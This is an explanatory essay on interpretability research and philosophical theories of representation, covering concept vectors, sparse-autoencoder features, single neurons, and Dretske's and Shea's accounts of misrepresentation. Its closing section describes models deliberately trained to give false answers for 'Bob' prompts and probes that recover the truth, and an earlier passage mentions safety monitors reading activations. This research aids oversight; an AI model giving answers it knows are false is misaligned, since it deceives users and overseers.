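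Their behavioural test gives some evidence that the model lacks a general concept of "next". They showed it an alphabet and a puzzle such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of order, and zero with ten or more out of order. There were only 20 puzzles for each alphabet, so the first drop is from seven correct answers to two. Even so, we would expect this trend from a model that had memorised the alphabet and could not apply "next" to a new order.

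The 2025 paper also compared 168 correct and 132 incorrect answers to open-ended questions, and found that a concept vector could be right when the answer was wrong. A model may identify the relation as "opposite" and then choose a poor opposite, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the concept was missing. But the vectors' consistency and the model's accuracy both rose as the researchers added examples to the prompt, up to about five, which suggests that the two are connected.

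In this paper, concept vectors taken from multiple-choice prompts barely steered the model, unlike those in the 2026 paper. The two papers differed in their selection of heads and their ambiguous prompts, so how well steering works across formats depends partly on such details.

### Changing a concept without changing the language

A representation can be both consistent across formats and important for the output. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this for simple objects, such as books and lemons, in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the activity at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

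| Layer of the copied activity | The model's most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the intervention changed the language but not the concept. To change the concept but keep the language, the researchers copied activity from the last part of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

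These results don't yet show that the concept is independent of language. The model might store "the German word for book" and have a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the activity for "book" over five prompts with different language pairs. If each representation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

concept part + average of the five language parts

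Averaging across languages keeps the concept part intact and partly cancels the language parts. The average raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model could not easily translate. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages didn't raise the probability, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from having more examples. Several other models also translated better from the average, including Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and Aya 23, which its developers trained to be multilingual.

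The averaged activity also worked in a different task. When the researchers inserted it into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model's definition was about as close to the dictionary's as when it saw the word itself. The model can therefore use the same representation to translate a word or to define it, and this kind of result is missing for function vectors.

The test is limited because the model was trained mostly on English. Wendler and colleagues had found that its middle layers favour English words even when neither the question nor the answer is in English, so the shared representation might be close to that of an English word. The concepts were also simple, and the researchers suggest studying words that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

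Dumas and colleagues studied objects and copied a layer's whole activity, while Opiełka and colleagues studied relations and individual heads. The separation between causal and consistent heads may therefore be specific to relations or appear only when researchers examine heads one by one.

### Input features and output features

A similar division appears among the features of sparse autoencoders. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights and listed the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if later layers left it unchanged.

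The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. To compute the output score, the researchers gave the model the words "In my experience," and greatly amplified the feature. They then found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

P = (1 − rank / number of tokens in the vocabulary) × probability

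The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without.

One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It was active for the word "primary", but amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, which means that amplifying it gave one of the "hair" tokens a probability of about 81% after "In my experience,". With a suitable amplification, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

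Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores mainly in the last third. Few features scored high on both. The paper gives no exact rate, but its plots show most features close to one axis or the other. One exception was a feature for "contact", with scores of 0.87 and 0.22. Amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses".

The "primary" and "contact" features show that a low output score doesn't mean a feature is unused. After "primary", the useful prediction is "school", not "primary" again. The later layers may be using the feature properly even though it doesn't promote its own word. The "hair" feature is closer to the direction for "hot", and the output score favours such features.

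Both scores depend on particular tokens, so neither tests whether a feature represents a concept across formats. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. An abstract feature could easily be among them, because it might respond to many different words without directly promoting any of them.

Selecting features by output score improves steering. On the benchmark AxBench, which rates steered text from 0 to 2, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 for one layer of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 for a later layer. These are gains of 86% and 21%. The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold because it compares the filtered results with the benchmark's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored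 about 1.07.

### Interpretable features and effective ones

If input and output features are mostly distinct, then features that are easy to understand may not be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored interpretability much as Heap and colleagues had, by how well a language model's descriptions predicted what activates each feature. They measured steering by having another model rate whether the altered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

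The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare the autoencoders' rankings by interpretability and by steering. Ignoring ties, τ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It was about 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

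The researchers then chose the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, whichever word that was. After this selection, τ fell to about 0.08, not significantly different from zero. The selected features also steered better than those chosen by output score (0.328 against 0.233 for the smaller Gemma model), although the researchers tried several groups and kept the best. A method that ignores what a feature means can therefore be very good at finding features that drive the output.

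The comparison was between whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show how interpretability and steering are related from one feature to the next. The fall in τ is also less surprising given that the interpretability score was still an average over a broad sample of each autoencoder's features, while the steering score now came from a selected few. The interpretability score also measures how well a description predicts what activates a feature, not the feature's effects, so it may be a poor guide to steering for that reason alone.

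### Forming a representation and using it

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the confusion in this field to a failure to separate two claims. The first, which researchers test with probes, is that a network forms a representation, so that a linear function can read a property from its activity. The second, which they test with interventions, is that the network uses this representation to produce its output.

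The proposed definition requires a researcher to state the model, the location within it, the property and the set of inputs. A representation has formed if some linear function of the activity at that location predicts the property with an average error below a stated limit. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output as a real change in the property would. The second condition applies only to representations that meet the first, so changing the output is not enough to show that the model represents the property.

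This makes claims easier to refute, but it doesn't require the representation to be the same across formats. If the inputs include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, one linear function may decode "antonym" from all of them even if each format represents it along a different direction. A probe can decode shape from four orthogonal points in the same way. A cross-condition test would show whether the formats share a direction.

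### Whether use should be required

Li and colleagues give two reasons to care whether a network uses a representation. An unused representation explains little about the network, and anyone who wants to control the network needs units that affect what it does.

Requiring a unit to affect the current output would exclude some units that do represent a concept. Someone who knows what an antonym is doesn't lose the concept while doing arithmetic. Likewise, a network may identify a relation correctly but not use it to produce its answer. For a safety monitor, the presence of the information may be enough, since the monitor reads the activity directly, whether or not the model acts on it.

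A weaker requirement is that the unit affects the output in some situations. Concept vectors meet it, because they change the answer when two relations compete in a prompt. But a large enough change to almost any direction will change the output, so the effect also has to fit the concept. An antonym vector should favour "sweet" after "salty" in an English prompt, "muerto" after "vivo" in a Spanish one, and the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The experiments with concept vectors cover the first two cases. In the third, the model would have to turn the relation into a letter that has nothing to do with opposites.

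## Whether a single neuron can stand for a concept

Concept vectors add up the outputs of several attention heads, and learned features need a second network to find them. A single neuron would be a simpler home for a concept, and researchers looked there first. Freiesleben offers a criterion for judging what they found. On this view, a part of a network represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

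1. The part is active when the network receives an instance of the concept.
2. Removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

To represent addition, a part of the network would have to be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve sums it used to solve. The part can be a combination of many neurons, so directions can qualify too. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but doubts that single units represent them.

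The criterion is stricter than a probe or an intervention alone, but a unit that only copies the output can still meet it. Unit B, for example, is active for every square, and switching it off may stop the network from answering "square". It is also active for the 40 mislabelled circles, but this doesn't disqualify it, because the first condition as worded doesn't require the unit to be inactive for circles.

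### Activation maximization

Much of the early enthusiasm for single neurons came from activation maximization, a technique that Olah and colleagues used in 2017. It starts with an image, calculates how each pixel affects one neuron's activity, and changes the pixels slightly to raise that activity. After many repetitions, a person looks at the image and decides what it shows. The method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

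Freiesleben points out that the picture depends heavily on the starting image and the exact objective. Three runs on one neuron produced pictures in which people might see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People also tend to look for familiar things, so they may miss an unnamed texture that the network uses. Even a clear picture of a cat would be weak evidence about either condition, since it shows one extreme input, not what happens without the neuron.

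Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Such a neuron might instead respond to a single property that nobody has thought of. *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a test of this idea for a neuron that responded to cats and cars. If the neuron responded to sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but researchers found that only cats and cars did.

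### Network dissection

Bau and colleagues introduced a more systematic method in 2017. Network dissection uses photographs in which annotators have outlined each concept, such as grass or an airplane. The units are channels, groups of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image, so each channel produces a map of where it is active. The researchers kept the strongest activity and compared its region with the annotators' outline:

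IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If two regions cover 100 pixels each and share 46, the score is 46/154, or about 0.30. According to Freiesleben, that is about the best score among the examples Bau and colleagues show, and they counted a unit as a detector if it scored only 0.04 or more. Two regions of 100 pixels reach that threshold if they share eight pixels.

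The threshold of 0.04 is low, but how it compares with chance depends on the size of the regions. If the unit and the concept each cover a random 1% of the pixels, the expected overlap gives a score of about 0.005, an eighth of the threshold. If each covers 10%, chance alone gives about 0.05. A precise unit can also have a low score. A channel that is active only on airplane tails might cover 20 of an airplane's 100 pixels and score 0.20.

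Bau and colleagues showed that the match between units and concepts was not random, because it became worse when they rotated the channels, replacing each with a mixture of several. But even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for matching a concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had any matching unit. Some concepts had many, up to 37 for "airplane".

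The overlap score concerns only the first condition. Freiesleben addresses the second with a 2018 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, who removed units and measured the effect on accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on the class that a removal affected fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce ResNet's ability to recognise airplanes only slightly.

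This doesn't follow if the losses come from removing one unit at a time. Suppose the later layers output "airplane" whenever at least five of the 37 units are active. Removing one unit would then have no effect when six or more are active, but removing all 37 would make that output impossible. The small losses are evidence that no single unit represents "airplane", but they leave open whether the 37 represent it together.

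Other evidence suggests that networks don't need such units. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised neurons for responding differently to different classes. Penalising this selectivity sometimes improved accuracy, and rewarding it reduced accuracy.

### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in the combined activity of many units instead of in single units. They trained a linear probe on this activity to separate images with a concept from images without it. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. If moving the activity along this direction changes the network's prediction, the concept influences that prediction. By this test, one image network relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines, and another associated aprons with women.

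The direction found for a concept depends on the examples used to find it. Freiesleben describes a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so a vector for "basketball" might really be a vector for "orange". Suppose a layer has one neuron for the pattern of seams on a basketball and one for orange. Basketballs give the activity (1, 1) and everything else in the collection gives (0, 0). The natural separating direction is then (1, 1). A pumpkin has activity (0, 1), so its projection onto that direction is half a basketball's. If the researcher adds pumpkins to the images without basketballs, the direction that separates the groups by the widest margin becomes (1, 0). Intervening along the original direction would not have exposed the mistake, because the network may use both colour and seams to recognise a basketball.

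### The return to single neurons

By 2023 many researchers had stopped treating single neurons as the basic unit for interpreting networks. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this view for AlexNet, an early image classifier whose principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, explained the network better than its neurons did.

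In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons would recombine the car feature, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The last layer of the same network, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons. After the architecture was changed, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

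InceptionV1 is a classifier, so a neuron in its last layer that responds to one kind of car may be little more than a copy of that car's label.

Language models are a better test, because they learn to predict text without such labels. Their neurons are in blocks called MLPs, which alternate with attention heads. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

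Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to understand, and the result is not an arbitrary mixture. But "iy" and "do it yourself" have little in common except their connection to "diy", so it's hard to name one concept that covers everything the neuron detects and nothing else.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes the method in more detail. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely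 polysemantic.

The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in ways that come close to Freiesleben's two conditions. Given only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A neuron described as responding to Colorado might also respond to Utah, but few random passages would mention Utah and expose the error. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone.

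### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. An MLP neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers w and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, it adds 3w when its activity is 3 and −2w when its activity is −2. The context determines only how much of w the neuron adds and with which sign.

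To interpret w, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. It estimates how a small change at layer ℓ alters the network's final state at the same token or a later one. Averaging these effects over many texts gives a matrix J. If u is the list of output weights for some token, then, apart from a final rescaling step,

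change in the token's score ≈ u · (Jw)

The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest values. At the last layer, this calculation reduces, up to a constant factor, to the dot product that gave the score for "hot".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some consistency is unavoidable, since each of a neuron's contributions is a multiple of the same list of numbers, w. The result is still informative because that list could easily promote a jumble of unrelated words. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

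Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It pushes the model toward outputting "John" both when the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel and when the text concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

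### One job and one property

These studies provide fairly good evidence that most neurons in the models they examined have one main function, and three different ways of counting support this conclusion. The studies provide much less evidence about whether that function is to represent a property or to promote an output.

The "John" neuron shows the difference, because an evangelist and a password cracker have nothing relevant in common except the name that comes next. In these examples, the neuron's one job is to promote that word. In a similar case from Cammarata's essay, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs, but a closer look showed that it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The audit had missed this because its tool covered only earlier text. One main job can include both a property of the text ("this passage is about the Titanic") and something close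 to a statement of the output ("the next word is 'boat'").

The J-lens can't easily separate neurons that represent an abstraction from neurons that only copy the trained output, because it describes a neuron by the words it promotes. Gurnee and colleagues wrote that it finds concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the same technique as reading out the concepts that a model represents. These are different claims, since a model may represent that a text is in French without being inclined to say "French". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses the J-lens to find the direction that most raises a token's score, but treats that direction only as a proxy for the concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. This noise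 could hide a neuron's second concept.

A neuron can promote a word without copying the output, because a neuron in the middle of a network may promote a word that later layers use but the model never outputs. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, a model needs the state as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encode the step from city to state. Because the state is not the answer, these neurons do more than promote the final word, although the evidence concerns sets of neurons and not single ones.

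In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, which suggests they responded to more than particular words, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Switching languages would directly test the "John" neuron. In French, the author of the fourth Gospel is "Jean", but the password tool is still called "John the Ripper". A neuron that promotes the English word should be active only for the tool, while one that represents the name in any language should be active for both.

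### How much depends on one neuron

Freiesleben's second condition is still difficult for a single neuron to meet. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. No single neuron holds the fact, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to it, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it.

Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in the experts chosen for each token, and their model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to hold the loss to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token because the largest model has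 36 times as many neurons. Each of those neurons might still have one clear function, but most can make only a small difference to any one prediction. The post did not test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, are more critical of neurons. They judge a set of units by how well it reconstructs a layer's activity and by whether the units remain distinguishable when several are active together. The second requirement is that

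μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

where μ is the largest overlap between two units and K is the number active at once. With ten active units the overlap must stay below 1/19, or about 0.05. With 2,000 it must stay below 0.00025. Neurons reconstructed the activity well but did badly on this test, probably in part because so many are active at the same time.

This need not contradict the other results, because Hu and colleagues count every coordinate of a layer's internal state as a neuron, while Cammarata and Tigges mean the units inside MLP blocks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream has much more need to compress features than the MLP neurons do, and that superposition in both would cause too much interference. A coordinate of the residual stream could then be a poor unit even if an MLP neuron is a good one.

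Hu and colleagues also trained a new kind of sparse autoencoder whose features did well on both tests. They compared these features with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings down into basic components. A few features matched a whole component. More often, it took several features from different layers to match one, so even units chosen for their clarity did not usually correspond one to one with human concepts.

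## Whether a unit can be wrong, and what it is then about

Freiesleben's conditions don't settle how to describe a unit that is active for something that isn't an instance of its concept. Unit B, from the network trained on mislabelled squares, is active for 40 dark circles. It may represent squares and be wrong about those 40 pictures, or it may represent whatever the annotators call a square and be right about all of them. Its activity is the same either way, so choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what makes a state about one thing and not another. Philosophers have offered several, mostly with people and animals in mind.

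### Why a representation should be able to be wrong

Smoke usually means fire, but if a stage machine makes the smoke, a person who sees it and believes there is a fire is mistaken, while the smoke itself isn't. Many philosophers think this possibility of error, which they call misrepresentation, distinguishes a representation from a mere correlation.

Errors explain behaviour. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a man who misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. If he is wrong by fifteen minutes, that also explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train has left. Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argues that learning from mistakes also requires misrepresentation.

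Correlation can't provide such explanations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, because each position still produces its own pattern of activity. We would naturally say that the visual system misrepresents where things are, but a measure of correlation would be the same with or without the glasses.

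If a state is about everything that triggers it, it can never be wrong. Shea's example is an odd-looking fox that someone takes for a dog. We could say that the person's state was about "dogs or odd-looking foxes", and was therefore correct. We could say the same about any other trigger, such as a shaggy sheep in poor light. This is called the disjunction problem, and an account of content has to include some reason why the state is about dogs but not odd-looking foxes.

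### Dretske's learning period

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from a strict definition of information. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r) = 1

and the probability would be lower without the signal. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes this certain. A lower threshold would have odd results. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make F and G each 91% likely, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that both hold. If F and G were independent, the probability of both would be only 0.83.

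By this definition, information is never false, but beliefs can be. Dretske explains the difference by how a state acquires its role. A child learns what a bird is from feedback on examples of birds and other animals, until some state in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds. The state still means "bird", so the child's belief is false.

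Everything a child learns to call "water" contains oxygen. To check whether the child's new state is about oxygen, Dretske proposes testing the child with rust or air, which also contain it. The child won't call these "water", so oxygen wasn't the property that caused the response.

By Dretske's definition, unit B doesn't carry the information that a picture shows a square, because the probability of a square when the unit is active is 500/540, or about 93%, and the definition requires 1. The probability that the label is "square" is 1, but Dretske doesn't count coincidences. If two people happened to make phone calls at the same moments, one phone's ringing would carry no information about the other call. Whether unit B carries information about the label therefore depends on why the annotators went wrong. If they always mistake a recognisable kind of dark circle for a square, their label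 depends on the picture in a regular way, and unit B carries information about the label. If they mislabelled 40 circles at random because they were tired, unit B can only have memorised those pictures.

The test with rust and air supports describing a unit by what is in the picture, since the finished network never receives a label. Unit B would then be about "squares and this kind of dark circle", and it made no errors in training. Unit A would be about squares, so it would be wrong if a new picture of a rhombus activated it, like the child who calls an airplane a bird.

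### Objections to the learning period

Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. The rhombus case raises a difficulty of this kind. A network's weights stop changing when training ends, so a rhombus that activates unit A the next day would also have activated it at the end of training. At that point, unit A's activity guaranteed only that the input was a square or a rhombus, so its response to the rhombus is not an error.

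Dretske could reply that rhombuses don't count because none appeared in training. His account already sets some possibilities aside. When we ask what a gauge indicates, for example, we ignore the possibility that its spring might break. Dretske accepts that deciding which conditions to treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. What a unit is about would then depend partly on what we count as part of its training.

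Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has a suitable causal structure, and that the account should have explained this structure. This is a problem for explaining how representation began, but it doesn't help us decide what unit B is about, because it applies equally to every candidate.

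Dretske's later work emphasised why a state comes to control behaviour. In Stich's summary, conditioning links an internal state to a movement because the state indicates some condition F, and indicating F then becomes the state's function. This makes the annotators' label a stronger candidate for what unit B is about. Training strengthened the unit's link to the answer "square" because the unit predicted that label, and training would have done so whatever the label meant.

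### Shea's task functions

For Shea, a component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation directly explains how the system performs its task function. A system has a task function if it reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances, and if that outcome has a history of natural selection, learning from feedback, helping an organism survive, or deliberate design.

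Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to little black things, which are usually nutritious insects. Their correlation with little black things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that little black things tend to be food. Their correlation with food explains it directly, without that addition, so by Shea's rule the cells represent food. When the frog snaps at an inedible pellet, the cells misrepresent the pellet as food.

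Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that theories of this type apply to language models because their training is enough like selection. Shea's account also covers trained networks, because it allows a correlation to develop while feedback shapes behaviour. But it has two different implications for unit B, depending on where the task function comes from.

Training rewarded the network for giving the annotators' label. If that feedback sets the task, the task is to answer as the annotators would, and unit B is about the label. The unit's correlation with the label explains success at this task directly, while its correlation with squares explains it only if we add that annotators usually call squares "square".

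The engineers, however, built the network to sort squares from circles, and it does so reliably enough, getting 960 of 1,000 right. If their design determines the task, the correlation with squares is the direct one, and unit B is wrong about the 40 dark circles.

| What settles the content | What unit B is about | Unit B on the 40 dark circles |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1983): information during learning | squares and a certain kind of dark circle | right |
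| Shea, if feedback sets the task | what the annotators call a square | right |
| Shea, if design sets the task | squares | wrong |

Shea mentions design but leaves it aside because it depends on what the designer has in mind, and so can't explain where meaning comes from in the first place. That is a good reason in a theory of minds, but it is less compelling for someone inspecting a network, who usually knows what the engineers wanted. Shea also accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical brain stimulation thereby acquires a task function, even though pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. A network that learns its annotators' mistakes is in a similar position.

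### What follows for unit A

If feedback sets the task, one could say that unit A represents the label, because it matches the label on 960 pictures. It would then seem to be wrong about the 40 dark circles, even though those are the only pictures on which it is more accurate than the network's answer.

Shea's account offers a way to avoid this conclusion. An algorithm usually needs different components to track different things. For example, one component may track an object's shape, another its colour, and a third may combine them to identify the kind of object. Saying what each component tracks explains more about how the system works than calling all three rough indicators of the kind of object.

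Suppose the network has another unit, D, that is active only for the mislabelled kind of dark circle, and the network answers "square" whenever A or D is active. We can explain all 1,000 answers if A tracks squares and D tracks those circles. On this reading, A is about squares even though training rewarded only the label. Treating A and D as unreliable signs of the label would not explain why combining them works so well. We can test whether the network combines A and D in this way by switching off D, which should make it answer "circle" for the 40 dark circles and leave its other answers unchanged.

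Sometimes there may be no definite answer about what a unit represents. Shea describes a simple robot with a component that correlates with the location of a charging point, which is also the only place worth reaching in the robot's world. Shea concludes that it is indeterminate whether the component represents the charging point or the place worth reaching. The content of a "square" unit would also be indeterminate if the network learned from 1,000 correct labels and used the unit for only one purpose, because "square" and "what annotators call a square" would pick out the same pictures throughout training.

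A second use can make the content more definite. Shea discusses an example from the philosopher Peacocke, in which an animal treats a predator 30 feet away as if it were 20 feet away, so it runs faster and survives more often. If the animal uses this state only for running away, Shea holds that the state means "30 feet", since that is the distance at which running at that speed helped it survive. The state can be systematically wrong only if another use, such as throwing stones, fixes its meaning as "20 feet". Unit B is used only to produce the answer, but a unit in a language model may serve many tasks, so more uses can help determine what it represents and when it is wrong.

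### Faces in electric outlets

Baker and colleagues use a similar idea to explain a common human error, seeing faces in electric outlets and other objects. If such an object produced the same response in the brain's fusiform face area as a real face does (the experiment they cite did find differences), then going by correlation alone, the area would represent "faces or face-like objects" and make no mistake. But if the area's job is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet would be a misrepresentation.

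They also describe misrepresentation that comes from the format of the information. Activity for faces and activity for outlets may form two groups that only a curved boundary can divide. If the next stage of processing can draw only straight boundaries, it will classify some outlets as faces even though the earlier activity distinguished them perfectly. In an artificial network, the equivalent would be a layer that separates squares from dark circles in a way the following layers can't use.

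The first explanation depends on the researcher's hypothesis about the task. That hypothesis is fairly safe for the face area, because recognising people matters a great deal to humans and classing outlets as faces doesn't. It is less safe for unit B, because either the engineers' purpose or the training target could reasonably define the task. A researcher who reports that a unit is wrong in 40 cases should therefore name the standard, as in "wrong about shape" or "wrong about the label".

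### Whether to require the possibility of error

The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity in a language network represents a property only if it meets three criteria. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes them in full, and in simpler terms they are:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
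3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property for some input.

Yetman accepts versions of the first two but rejects the third. Harding includes it so that representation can explain success and misrepresentation can explain failure. Yetman replies that an accurate map of Toronto can also make someone fail reliably, if they hold it the wrong way round. A map that is correct only about the highways is as good as a perfect one for a driver who stays on them. Success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state but can't be false.

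The examples with maps show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But they don't show that something could be a map if it couldn't be wrong, and the second example relies on a map that is mostly wrong. The argument from knowledge is also open to question. Nobody can know something false, but a state that counts as knowledge in one case might have been a false belief in another.

The third criterion makes a difference for exact copies of the output. Suppose unit B always matches the network's answer, and later layers use it to produce that answer. Unit B then carries information about the answer that the network uses, so Yetman's conditions would allow us to say that it represents the answer. But if the two can never differ, unit B can't misrepresent the answer, and Harding's criterion excludes it. This exclusion is weakened because the criterion only requires misrepresentation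 to be possible "in principle", and a researcher could disturb a later layer so that the network answered "circle" while unit B remained active. The criterion is more useful for asking which property a unit is about, since in ordinary use unit B can't be wrong about the answer but could be wrong about shape in 40 cases.

### Models trained to err for Bob

To see whether a unit follows the truth or the trained answer, researchers need a network in which the two often differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such networks for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. Each question had two possible answers. Training rewarded the true answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice", and the answer given by a false but fairly plausible rule when it contained "Bob".

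| Question | Bob says yes if ... |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | the city's longitude is greater than zero |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this review positive? | it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

On the question about hemispheres, Alice and Bob agree about Tokyo, which is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich. They disagree about New York, where Alice says yes and Bob says no, and about Sydney, where Alice says no and Bob says yes.

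The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". In the "Alice" prompts, the model's answer matches the truth, so a successful probe could be detecting either. When the model answers a "Bob" prompt falsely, a probe that detects the truth should still be correct, while one that detects the model's upcoming answer should make the same error as the model.

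Most probes stayed close to the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured this as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores measure how well a probe's ranking matches the true answers. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. The researchers then made the test harder by training probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered 75% of the gap, calculated from the unrounded scores.

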